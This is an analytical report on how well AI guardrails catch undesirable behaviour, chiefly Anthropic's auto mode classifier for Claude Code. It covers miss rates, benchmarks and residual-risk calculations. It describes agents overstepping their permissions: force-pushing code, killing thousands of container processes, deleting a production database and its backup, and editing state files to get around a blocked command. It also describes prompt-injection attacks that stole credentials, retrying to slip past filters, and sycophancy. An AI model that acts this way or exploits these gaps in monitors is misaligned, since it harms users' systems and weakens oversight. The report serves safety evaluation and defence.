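Auto mode also runs a check when the agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task that the main agent invented would look authorised. The classifier can stop the delegation before this happens. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions, but can then only add a warning.

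### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested auto mode on real tool calls by its employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarm rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The first stage caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, and both stages together caught 83%. The second stage therefore released 11% of the overeager actions that the first had caught (1 − 83 ÷ 93.4). For the synthetic leaks, the share was 4%.

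Without the second stage, auto mode would block about one harmless call in 12. Assuming one call in 1,000 is overeager, the method used earlier to compare thresholds favours adding the second stage unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. The system escalates to the user only after three consecutive blocks or 20 in one session.

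These retries also give an overeager agent more than one chance to get an action past the classifier. If it tried a new version of the same action after each block, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts the same way and the agent has instructions not to work around a block.

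The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because it represents only 9 of 52 actions. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The share released by the second stage is based on only about five actions, so it could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 22%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

The measured miss rate could also be too low because of how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which may have made the classifier better at catching these actions than new ones.

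Even a low false alarm rate can produce many blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites the software firm Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 harmless calls and the errors were independent. Someone would have to check the blocked calls to find out how many were blocked correctly.

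### Permission that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. In one example, the user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushed, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. In another, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the classifier's prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

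It is easier to judge whether an action is permitted when someone has written the rules down. In the main test by Jing and colleagues, the two guardrails that made no mistakes received the policy and the evidence with each request. Auto mode's classifier, however, often has to infer what the user wants from a casual remark.

The user's own words can strongly affect what auto mode approves. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, describes an attempt to test auto mode by telling Claude Code which call to make. When the researchers put this instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented, so they had to move it to the system prompt to get a useful test. Approving what the user asks for is generally right, but it gives little protection to someone who pastes in harmful instructions without understanding them.

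By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. It includes sending code or secrets to outside services. Anthropic had also started giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help it judge an action's effects, but they don't show what the user meant by "clean up".

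### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests where the user's goal was clear but the limits were not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four maintenance tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting files left over from earlier work. The prompts vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much the action could affect, and how risky the setting is.

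Claude Code performed 253 actions that changed something. According to besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus labelled each action safe or unsafe and people checked its labels. The table combines the summary's counts with the paper's percentages.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier checked** | 91 (27 blocked, 64 allowed) | 69 (22 blocked, 47 allowed) | 160 |
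| **Allowed without a check** | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| **Total** | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. Coverage was 64%, since 91 of the 142 actions reached the classifier. The classifier missed 64 of those 91, or 70.3%, so its recall was 30%. Multiplying coverage by this recall gives an end-to-end recall of 19%.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it checked and 32% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it did no better than blocking actions at random. It did block more often when there were signs of danger. When a request could affect many objects instead of one, the miss rate fell from 94.4% to 77.6%, and in riskier settings the false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, according to besthub.dev. But detecting that an action is dangerous doesn't establish whether the user allowed it, and Anthropic also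 found that most misses came from misjudging what the user had allowed.

The other 51 misses were file edits inside the project, which auto mode never checks. Agents often used such edits to get the same result as a shell command. For example, when the usual command for deleting leftover files was unavailable, they edited the files that record the system's state. The miss rate for this task was 92.9%. Even if the classifier had caught 83% of the unsafe actions it received, auto mode would have missed 47% of the total. None of the improvements that Anthropic described in August sends these edits to the classifier.

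### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites the 17% and 81% miss rates together as evidence that permission checks leave many errors, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic's 17% is the share of noticed overeager actions, mostly from ordinary work, that the classifier would have allowed. Ji and colleagues' 81% is the share of unsafe actions that auto mode allowed on tasks written to make permission unclear, including edits it never checked.

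The harm from a miss may differ too. A force-push can destroy other people's work, while version control can often reverse an edit inside the project. People may also disagree about what an ambiguous request allows, and therefore about the labels. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and don't regard the results as contradictory.

A team that uses auto mode can't assume that its own miss rate will match either the 17% for Anthropic's overeager actions or the 81% for those in AmPermBench. If 90% of the team's overeager actions resembled Anthropic's and 10% resembled those in AmPermBench, the miss rate would be 0.90 × 17% + 0.10 × 81% = 23%. With an even split, it would be 49%. The team could lower the rate by giving more precise instructions and by checking edits to files that control other systems.

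It could also use an agent that attempts fewer overeager actions. Tu and Tu trained a small model to complete tasks without using more access than it needed. On 500 held-out tasks, the share of runs that used excessive access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They recommend such training in addition to permission checks. Multiplying the benefits of the training and the checks would again assume independence, and the overeager actions that remain after training may be the ones that are hard for a classifier to recognise, as happened with o3's medical errors.

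### Deliberate attacks

In red-teaming by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% figure to real traffic.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection for Anthropic, trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None succeeded, but this is weak evidence of high recall because the same attacks rarely worked even without auto mode. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with permission checks turned off, or about 2 of 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the test doesn't measure how well it would protect an agent that is easier to deceive.

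Attacks on OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with automatic review, so the review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The comparison between companies is less informative, because the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

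### People compared with the classifier

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude plans on 14 August 2026. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code extended this to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic had compared auto mode with the human approval it was replacing to support the change. A person who approves or rejects actions has a recall and a false alarm rate, just as a detector does.

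For the main comparison, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 commands and testers alone stopped 6. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

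| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both missed the same 110 commands. If their misses had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 100 (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053). A difference this large would be unlikely by chance if the sessions were independent, but if many testers saw the same few commands, the result could depend heavily on those commands.

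If an action had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110. If the tester's misses had been independent of auto mode's, the total would have fallen to about 100, still a small improvement. The main problem was that the testers caught so little. A reviewer who caught 80% of the commands that auto mode allowed would have reduced the misses to 23.

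The overlap also shows how much a test set of noticed cases, like Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, can understate a miss rate. Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers rejected, so a test set made from those commands would have given a miss rate of 4%, compared with 11% on all 1,053 commands.

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same. The later rate is only slightly higher than the rate at which people reject permission requests of all kinds in ordinary use, which is about 3%.

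Many actions also run without anyone being asked to approve them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests turned off, and nearly half of command-line users have set rules that let some shell commands run without asking. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, people would be asked to approve at most 75% of them. With the testers' recall of 13.6%, end-to-end recall would be at most about 10%.

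The setting was artificial, and Anthropic had an interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The study also didn't test people's main advantage over a classifier, which is that they know what they meant by a request such as "clean up the PR". The dangerous commands in the study were clearly dangerous, so the testers didn't need that knowledge to spot them. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode rejected, so we can't compare the two at the same false alarm rate.

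Anthropic's claim is mostly about typical reviewers. In an interview quoted by Willison, Cat Wu said of Claude Code that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic had acknowledged in March that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action.

Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, but they are harder to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they leave out harm that the safety systems missed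 and are not rates for all sessions.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such reviews may work better if they are rare and cover larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably unrelated to safety, but they suggest that people are reading the plans.

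## From recall to residual exposure

Residual exposure is the expected number of undesirable outputs or actions that still take effect in a given period. It depends on the miss rate, how much a company's systems do, and how often the behaviour occurs. The same miss rate can therefore leave one company with a single harmful action a year and another with dozens a day.

### The formula

A system that handles N cases a day, of which a share b are undesirable, produces N × b undesirable cases. A guardrail prevents one of them only if it receives the case, flags it, and the flag stops the effect, so

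residual exposure = N × b × (1 − c × r × p)

Here c is coverage, r is recall on the cases the guardrail receives, and p is the share of correct flags that prevent the effect. In the earlier pipeline example, the system prevented 360 of 1,000 undesirable actions, so the residual exposure was 640.

Late flags and retries are two reasons p can fall below 100%. If a blocked agent reaches the same undesirable result another way, the block has not prevented that result.

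r should be measured on cases that would take effect if undetected. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that monitors for harmful requests have lower recall on requests the model answers than on those it refuses, so average recall over both overstates the monitor's usefulness.

Deployers rarely know all the terms.

| Term | What a deployer usually knows |
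|---|---|
| **Volume** | The exact number, from logs |
| **Base rate** | A rough guess, unless people have labelled random samples of live traffic |
| **Coverage** | Which steps the guardrail checks, but not how many undesirable actions happen elsewhere |
| **Recall** | A figure from a test set, often someone else's |
| **Share of flags that prevent the effect** | When each flag arrived, but seldom whether the agent found another route |
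| **Severity** | A judgement based on past incidents |

The base rate is especially hard to establish before launch. If an agent takes one overeager action in every 10,000 calls, a test of 10,000 calls has a 37% chance of showing none, but at a million calls a day the agent will take about 100 such actions daily. To extrapolate from smaller tests, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour, then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

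Some researchers use "residual risk" for only part of this formula. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines it as the probability that a guardrail accepts an output, given that the output is harmful, which is simply the miss rate. Cong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRiskBench*, define it as the share of risky agent runs that still violate a policy after the guardrail has acted, or 1 − c × r × p. Neither definition includes volume or the base rate, so two companies with the same residual risk in this sense could have very different exposures. (Laws and standards use the term in other ways again.)

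A deployer also has to decide when an action takes effect. In an audit of a shop's marketing agent, Cong and colleagues found that 8% of workflows ended in a policy violation, but their residual risk measure was 61%. The two rates have different denominators, and the second also counts problems that have not yet caused harm, such as an unsent email draft containing confidential prices. Counting the draft is sensible if the agent will probably send it, but a deployer who counts both the draft and the sent email counts one failure twice.

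### Weighting by severity

Residual risk, in the sense used here, multiplies the exposure to each kind of undesirable case by the harm one such case does, and adds up the results:

residual risk = Σₖ N × bₖ × (1 − cₖ × rₖ × pₖ) × sₖ

The subscript k marks the kind of case, and sₖ is its average severity. Suppose an agent takes 100 overeager actions a day, of which 90 take one minute each to repair, 9 take 100 minutes each, and one takes 10,000 minutes. If a guardrail misses 17% of each kind, the expected damage is about 15 + 153 + 1,700 = 1,868 minutes of repair a day. These figures are assumptions, but they show how one rare kind of action can account for most of the expected damage. Catching all 90 minor actions would reduce it by less than 1%, whereas halving the miss rate on the most serious kind would reduce it by 45%.

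Real incidents vary at least as much. In one case that auto mode stopped at Anthropic, Claude had tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic grades harm from 0, for a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

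Such a scale is useful for ranking incidents, but its scores can't simply replace sₖ in the formula. Two database deletions would total 14 and outweigh the leak of a company's entire source code, which scores 10. A deployer needs a unit whose sums are meaningful, such as money or hours of repair work, though some harms are hard to express in either.

### A million agent calls a day

In Anthropic's tests on employees' sessions, the auto mode classifier had a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose that it checks 1,000,000 calls a day, that 1 in 10,000 is overeager, and that every block prevents the action. We count only calls that reach the classifier, so coverage is 100%.

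The agents then attempt 100 overeager actions a day. The classifier blocks 83, and 17 get through. Because the miss rate is uncertain, the number that get through could be from about 9 to 30. The classifier also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 acceptable calls, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Overeager calls | Get through (range) | Acceptable calls blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
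|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 170 (90–300) | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17 (9–30) | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.7 (0.9–3) | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Exposure changes by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows, far more than the uncertainty in the miss rate. Yet the number of blocks hardly changes. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the classifier blocks 4,083 calls, and at 1 in 100,000 it blocks 4,008. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.4075% would produce the same difference, so a deployer can't infer the base rate by counting blocks.

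Labelling some of the blocks works better. The number of correct blocks is N × b × r and the number of misses is N × b × (1 − r), so

misses = correct blocks × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

In the example, the estimate of the day's misses is 83 × 0.17 ÷ 0.83 = 17. If people label a random sample of 500 blocks and find that 10 are correct, the 95% interval for the day's misses runs from about 9 to 30, even if the miss rate is exactly 17%. Labelling more blocks would narrow the interval.

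Relaxing the other assumptions raises the exposure. If the agent gets the same result another way after one in ten correct blocks, p is 90% and the number of overeager actions that take effect rises from 17 to 25. Edits inside the project folder, which auto mode doesn't check, would add to that.

Test results give only a rough idea of a realistic base rate. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four coding agents, with their permission checks turned off, on harmless tasks that offered chances to overstep. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that also contains the only copy of some production passwords. The agents took an overeager action in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent software and the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code.

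If we assume 50 calls per run and one overeager call in each overeager run, those rates correspond to between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 180 calls being overeager. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, since Qu and colleagues designed the scenarios to tempt the agents. A deployer who changes the agent software or the model should measure the base rate again.

### Sycophancy in relationship advice

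Anthropic's grader flagged 25% of conversations about relationships as sycophantic. It graded them afterwards, so it didn't block any answers. Suppose a developer adds a guardrail that checks every such conversation and replaces each sycophantic answer it flags with a better one. If 25% is the true base rate, 250 of every 1,000 conversations would be sycophantic without the guardrail. The recall figures below are assumptions.

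| Guardrail's recall | Conversations corrected | Conversations still sycophantic | Users who meet at least one in ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75 | 175 | 85% |
| 50% | 125 | 125 | 74% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 40% |

The last column assumes that sycophancy and misses are independent from one conversation to the next. Even at 80% recall, two in five people who seek advice ten times would receive at least one sycophantic answer.

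False alarms matter less here than for the agent because the behaviour is more common. At 80% recall and an assumed false alarm rate of 2%, the guardrail would replace 15 good answers and 200 sycophantic ones per 1,000 conversations. The base rate is less certain. Under the two pairs of grader error rates assumed earlier, a flag rate of 25% would mean that 24% or 40% of conversations were sycophantic. At 50% recall, between about 118 and 198 sycophantic answers per 1,000 conversations would remain.

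Exposure also varies between users. In Anthropic's data, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common when they did. Someone who habitually argues with the chatbot will therefore probably encounter sycophancy more often than average.

Suppose each user has ten conversations, and the guardrail's recall is 50% for all users. A quarter of users push back a lot and get a sycophantic answer in 70% of their conversations, while the rest get one in 10%. The overall base rate is 25%, and the average user receives 1.25 sycophantic answers that the guardrail missed. But users who push back a lot receive an average of 3.5, and the others 0.5.

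The gap widens if the guardrail is worse at detecting when the model gives in to users who push back. If recall were 30% for those users and 97% for everyone else, overall recall would still be about 50%, but the users who push back would receive 4.9 missed answers each on average, and the others almost none.

The exposure formula counts five missed answers to one person the same as one missed answer to each of five people. The harm may well be greater in the first case, since someone who hears five times that their partner is to blame has more reason to believe it. A deployer can check for this by reporting both total exposure and exposure per user, including the figure for the most exposed users.

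### Preventing a case and discovering a behaviour

A detector that is too weak to prevent most cases can still reveal that a behaviour exists. If recall is r and misses are independent, the probability of at least one flag in n occurrences is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 30% recall, ten occurrences give a 97% chance of at least one flag, although on average seven of the ten would take effect. A developer who fixes the cause after a flag may prevent many later cases, including ones the detector would have missed.

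More occurrences of a behaviour don't make detection more likely if the detector can't recognise it. An overall recall of 30% could mean that the detector has a 30% chance of catching each case, or that it always catches 30% of the behaviours and never catches the rest. In the second case, a behaviour it can't recognise would produce no flags even if it occurred a thousand times.

Cong and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind in guardrails for business agents. Their test cases end in an action that looks routine but breaks a rule because of something earlier in the run. For example, an agent copies internal prices into a draft promotional email, then sends it to an outside marketing platform. A guardrail that checked each action against rules let through 13% of the violations that were visible in the action itself, but all of those that depended on earlier steps. GuardAgent, which reasons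 about the whole run, let through 39% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. If its misses are independent, it should detect a recurring problem within a few occurrences, but it misses too many violations to prevent the problem.

Reviewers learn of a new behaviour from a flag only if they notice it among the false alarms. In the agent example, suppose a new kind of overeager action occurs ten times a day and the classifier catches 30% of them. That adds three correct blocks a day to about 4,000 false ones. Reviewers who read a random 1% of blocks would find one of these actions about once a month. If they read 10%, they would find one every three or four days. Grouping the blocks by type of action before sampling could help them find the new behaviour sooner.

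Users may not report the cases that the detector misses. An Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations found rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected at first rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. If a detector misses such conversations, positive ratings will not reveal the problem either.

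### Whether a partial guardrail is worth having

Anthropic argues that auto mode's classifier is valuable if it makes autonomous work substantially safer than running without checks, even if it isn't flawless. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is much more sceptical about guardrail products. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) notes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, but that in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". Willison has said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through.

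The two positions are easier to reconcile if accidents are separated from attacks. An overeager agent is trying to finish a task and isn't searching for gaps in the classifier. Under the assumptions above, auto mode reduces the overeager actions that take effect from 100 a day to 17, which is a large benefit. By August 2026 Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems, and worries more about prompt injection.

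False confidence can cancel a guardrail's benefit even when the harmful actions are accidents. If a guardrail misses 17% of overeager actions, a team that lets its agents do six times as much unsupervised work will have slightly more exposure than it had without the guardrail (6 × 17% = 102%). The increase in work is probably smaller in practice. According to Anthropic, people on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If overeager actions rose in proportion, 21 a day would take effect instead of 17. The team could also make missed actions more severe, for example by trusting the classifier enough to give the agent access to production systems.

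Higher recall increases the number of attempts an attacker is likely to need, but it doesn't rule out a successful attack, because attackers can try again. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about an even chance of getting at least one attack through in 14 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. If the filter catches 99%, reaching the same chances takes 69 and 230 attempts.

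Measured attack success rates show a similar rise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when they adapted over 100 attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at exactly 0.1% would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success. An attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page doesn't need to retry, because if 10,000 agents read the page and 0.1% follow the instructions, ten attacks succeed.

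Operators can limit retries by suspending an account after a flag. At 95% recall, an attacker who loses access after one flag has only a 5% chance per account of getting past the classifier. This makes even a partial filter useful, but suspension works only when the operator can identify the attacker. It doesn't stop instructions on a web page, because they don't come from an account.

Some attacks also contain almost nothing a detector could recognise. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no basis for flagging it. Auto mode's later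 ban on sending secrets outside is meant to stop this, but other harmful requests can look just as legitimate. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a command before the tests. The command is presented as a way to download model files but actually steals data.

A second detector doesn't necessarily help. Auto mode's probe screens tool results, so it would not have checked the prompt the employee pasted. Anthropic concludes that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

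Sycophancy falls between accidental failures and deliberate attacks, because a user who wants reassurance may rephrase a question several times without intending to defeat a guardrail. If the model gives a sycophantic answer each time and the guardrail has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, at least one of five answers will get through 67% of the time. The users who most want agreement are therefore also the most likely to receive a sycophantic answer that the guardrail misses.

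### Lowering risk without better recall

Developers can also reduce the number of undesirable actions, or the harm each one does. Suppose a sandbox makes 80% of the overeager actions in the agent example harmless, including 80% of those the classifier misses. The number of harmful actions would fall from 17 a day to 3.4. To get the same result by improving only the classifier, the developer would have to raise its recall from 83% to 96.6%.

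Narrower permissions make some actions impossible. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete rows, either by mistake or because of an attack. Willison recommends that agents never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. This restriction makes agents less useful, since an email assistant normally has all three.

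Developers can keep more of an agent's usefulness by restricting how it uses its tools. In one design that Willison reviews, the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry could corrupt the message but couldn't change the recipient.

Sandboxes set limits on everything the agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but denies network access by default. The agent needs fewer approvals within these limits, and Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%. Willison trusts such limits more than AI-based checks because the limits are deterministic.

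Deterministic limits can still have gaps. An outside party reported one in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents there with the attacker's API key, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic closed the gap by rejecting any key except the session's own. Isolation can also reduce what other monitors cover. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, and companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it.

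Failures are less severe when the agent's actions can be reversed. Cowork, for example, can let Claude edit the files in a folder but not delete them. A backup helps only if the agent can't reach it. In 2026, according to Qu and colleagues, a coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS along with a backup on the same storage volume. A leak can't be reversed, so a deployment also needs limits on where the agent can send data.

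Agents also overstep less often if they are told what they may do or ask when in doubt. When Qu and colleagues stated in the prompt what the user had agreed to, the share of overeager runs for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code fell from 15.8% to 3.9%. The effect may generally be smaller. For another model, the effect was 17.1 percentage points in one test but 2.6 in a larger one that also varied other features of the tasks.

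OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the other three agents. It also completed slightly more tasks. But the agents differ in other ways, and the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out, so asking the user may explain only part of the difference.

Training can reduce how often the model attempts the behaviour. Sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, after Anthropic trained the newer model on scenarios in which users push back. Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between the two models, so the new training data may not explain the whole reduction.

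With the assumed guardrail at 50% recall, halving the base rate would reduce sycophantic conversations from 125 to about 63 per 1,000. Raising recall to 75% would have the same effect, but might also replace more good answers.

Training matters more for sycophancy than for agents' actions, because the other measures offer little protection against it. A chatbot needs no special permissions to give bad advice, and a sandbox doesn't stop the user from reading it. Backups can't undo what the user does because of the advice, such as leaving a partner.

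## What deployers report and what a useful report contains

A company that buys a chatbot or an agent takes on the risk that remains after safeguards, but usually depends on the developer for many of the numbers needed to calculate it. Several official texts tell organisations to document or limit this residual risk. None of the texts examined here requires a recall figure.

### What the official texts require

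*Framing Risk* (2023) is part of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", wording taken from ISO Guide 73, the international vocabulary for risk management. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it does. Residual risk is then close to exposure weighted by severity, but it covers every risk a system poses, not only the cases a detector misses.

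NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends, in Manage 1.4, that organisations document the negative residual risks to "both downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". It defines residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which is less clear than the ISO wording. A company could argue that its guardrail mitigates the risk of overeager actions, and leave out the actions that the guardrail misses. The ISO definition clearly includes those actions, because they remain after treatment.

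Other items in the framework come close to recommending recall estimates. Measure 2.3 covers performance in conditions similar to deployment, Measure 2.13 covers how well the measurements work, and Measure 1.1 covers documenting the risks that an organisation can't or won't measure. A company that followed all three for a sycophancy detector would have to estimate the detector's recall on something like real traffic or admit that it had not. But it could follow Manage 1.4 with a paragraph that contains no numbers. NIST is revising the framework, so these items may change.

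The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on residual risk apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. They probably do not cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for acceptable risk, but it requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider could therefore commit in advance to a minimum recall, or choose a different metric.

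The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, appears not to have changed this wording. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page includes the amendments and marks none in this article. The Omnibus did postpone the high-risk duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards for compliance as one reason for the delay. A provider that wants to follow an official method for measuring a guardrail may therefore have to wait for one.

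Providers of high-risk systems must also declare how accurate their systems are. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* puts the expected performance figures in the instructions for use, where deployers can find them. But these figures would normally describe the system's main task, such as ranking job applicants, not a guardrail attached to it. Even if they included the guardrail's accuracy, that figure could be high while its recall was low.

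The Omnibus comes closest to requiring evidence about a detector in its new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems that could foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack adequate safeguards, which can include content classifiers. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. A provider that relied on a classifier could hardly demonstrate this without measuring how much the classifier misses, but the recital does not prescribe a measure or a minimum.

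### What OpenAI's system cards disclose

Some developers publish more than these texts require. OpenAI gave the precision and recall of its deception monitor for GPT-5, and Anthropic published miss rates for auto mode. OpenAI's 2026 system cards also estimate how often a new model would break the company's content rules on ordinary traffic.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, which means 466 violations per million answers. To make the estimate, staff took conversations typical of recent use of the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each one. An automatic system then labelled the results. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of about 0.056%, or 560 per million. The increase doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse,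 because the two estimates used conversations from different periods and with different models. Both estimates also leave out OpenAI's other safeguards, so fewer violations should reach users.

OpenAI's discussion of these estimates gives no recall or false alarm rate for the automatic labeller. For behaviour this rare, even small labelling errors can change the estimates a great deal. The table applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to the flag rate of 560 per million under two pairs of assumed error rates.

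| Assumed recall of the labeller | Assumed false alarm rate | True violations per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 75 |
| 50% | 0 | 1,120 |

The second estimate is 15 times the first. In the first row, the labeller wrongly flags only one acceptable answer in 2,000, but these false alarms make up 89% of its flags.

OpenAI reports a labelling problem of this kind elsewhere in the GPT-5.5 card. On a set of difficult prompts, the model scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, against 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Staff traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. OpenAI's policies permit these translations. Without that check, a reader would have mistaken the grader's false alarms for a decline in the model's behaviour.

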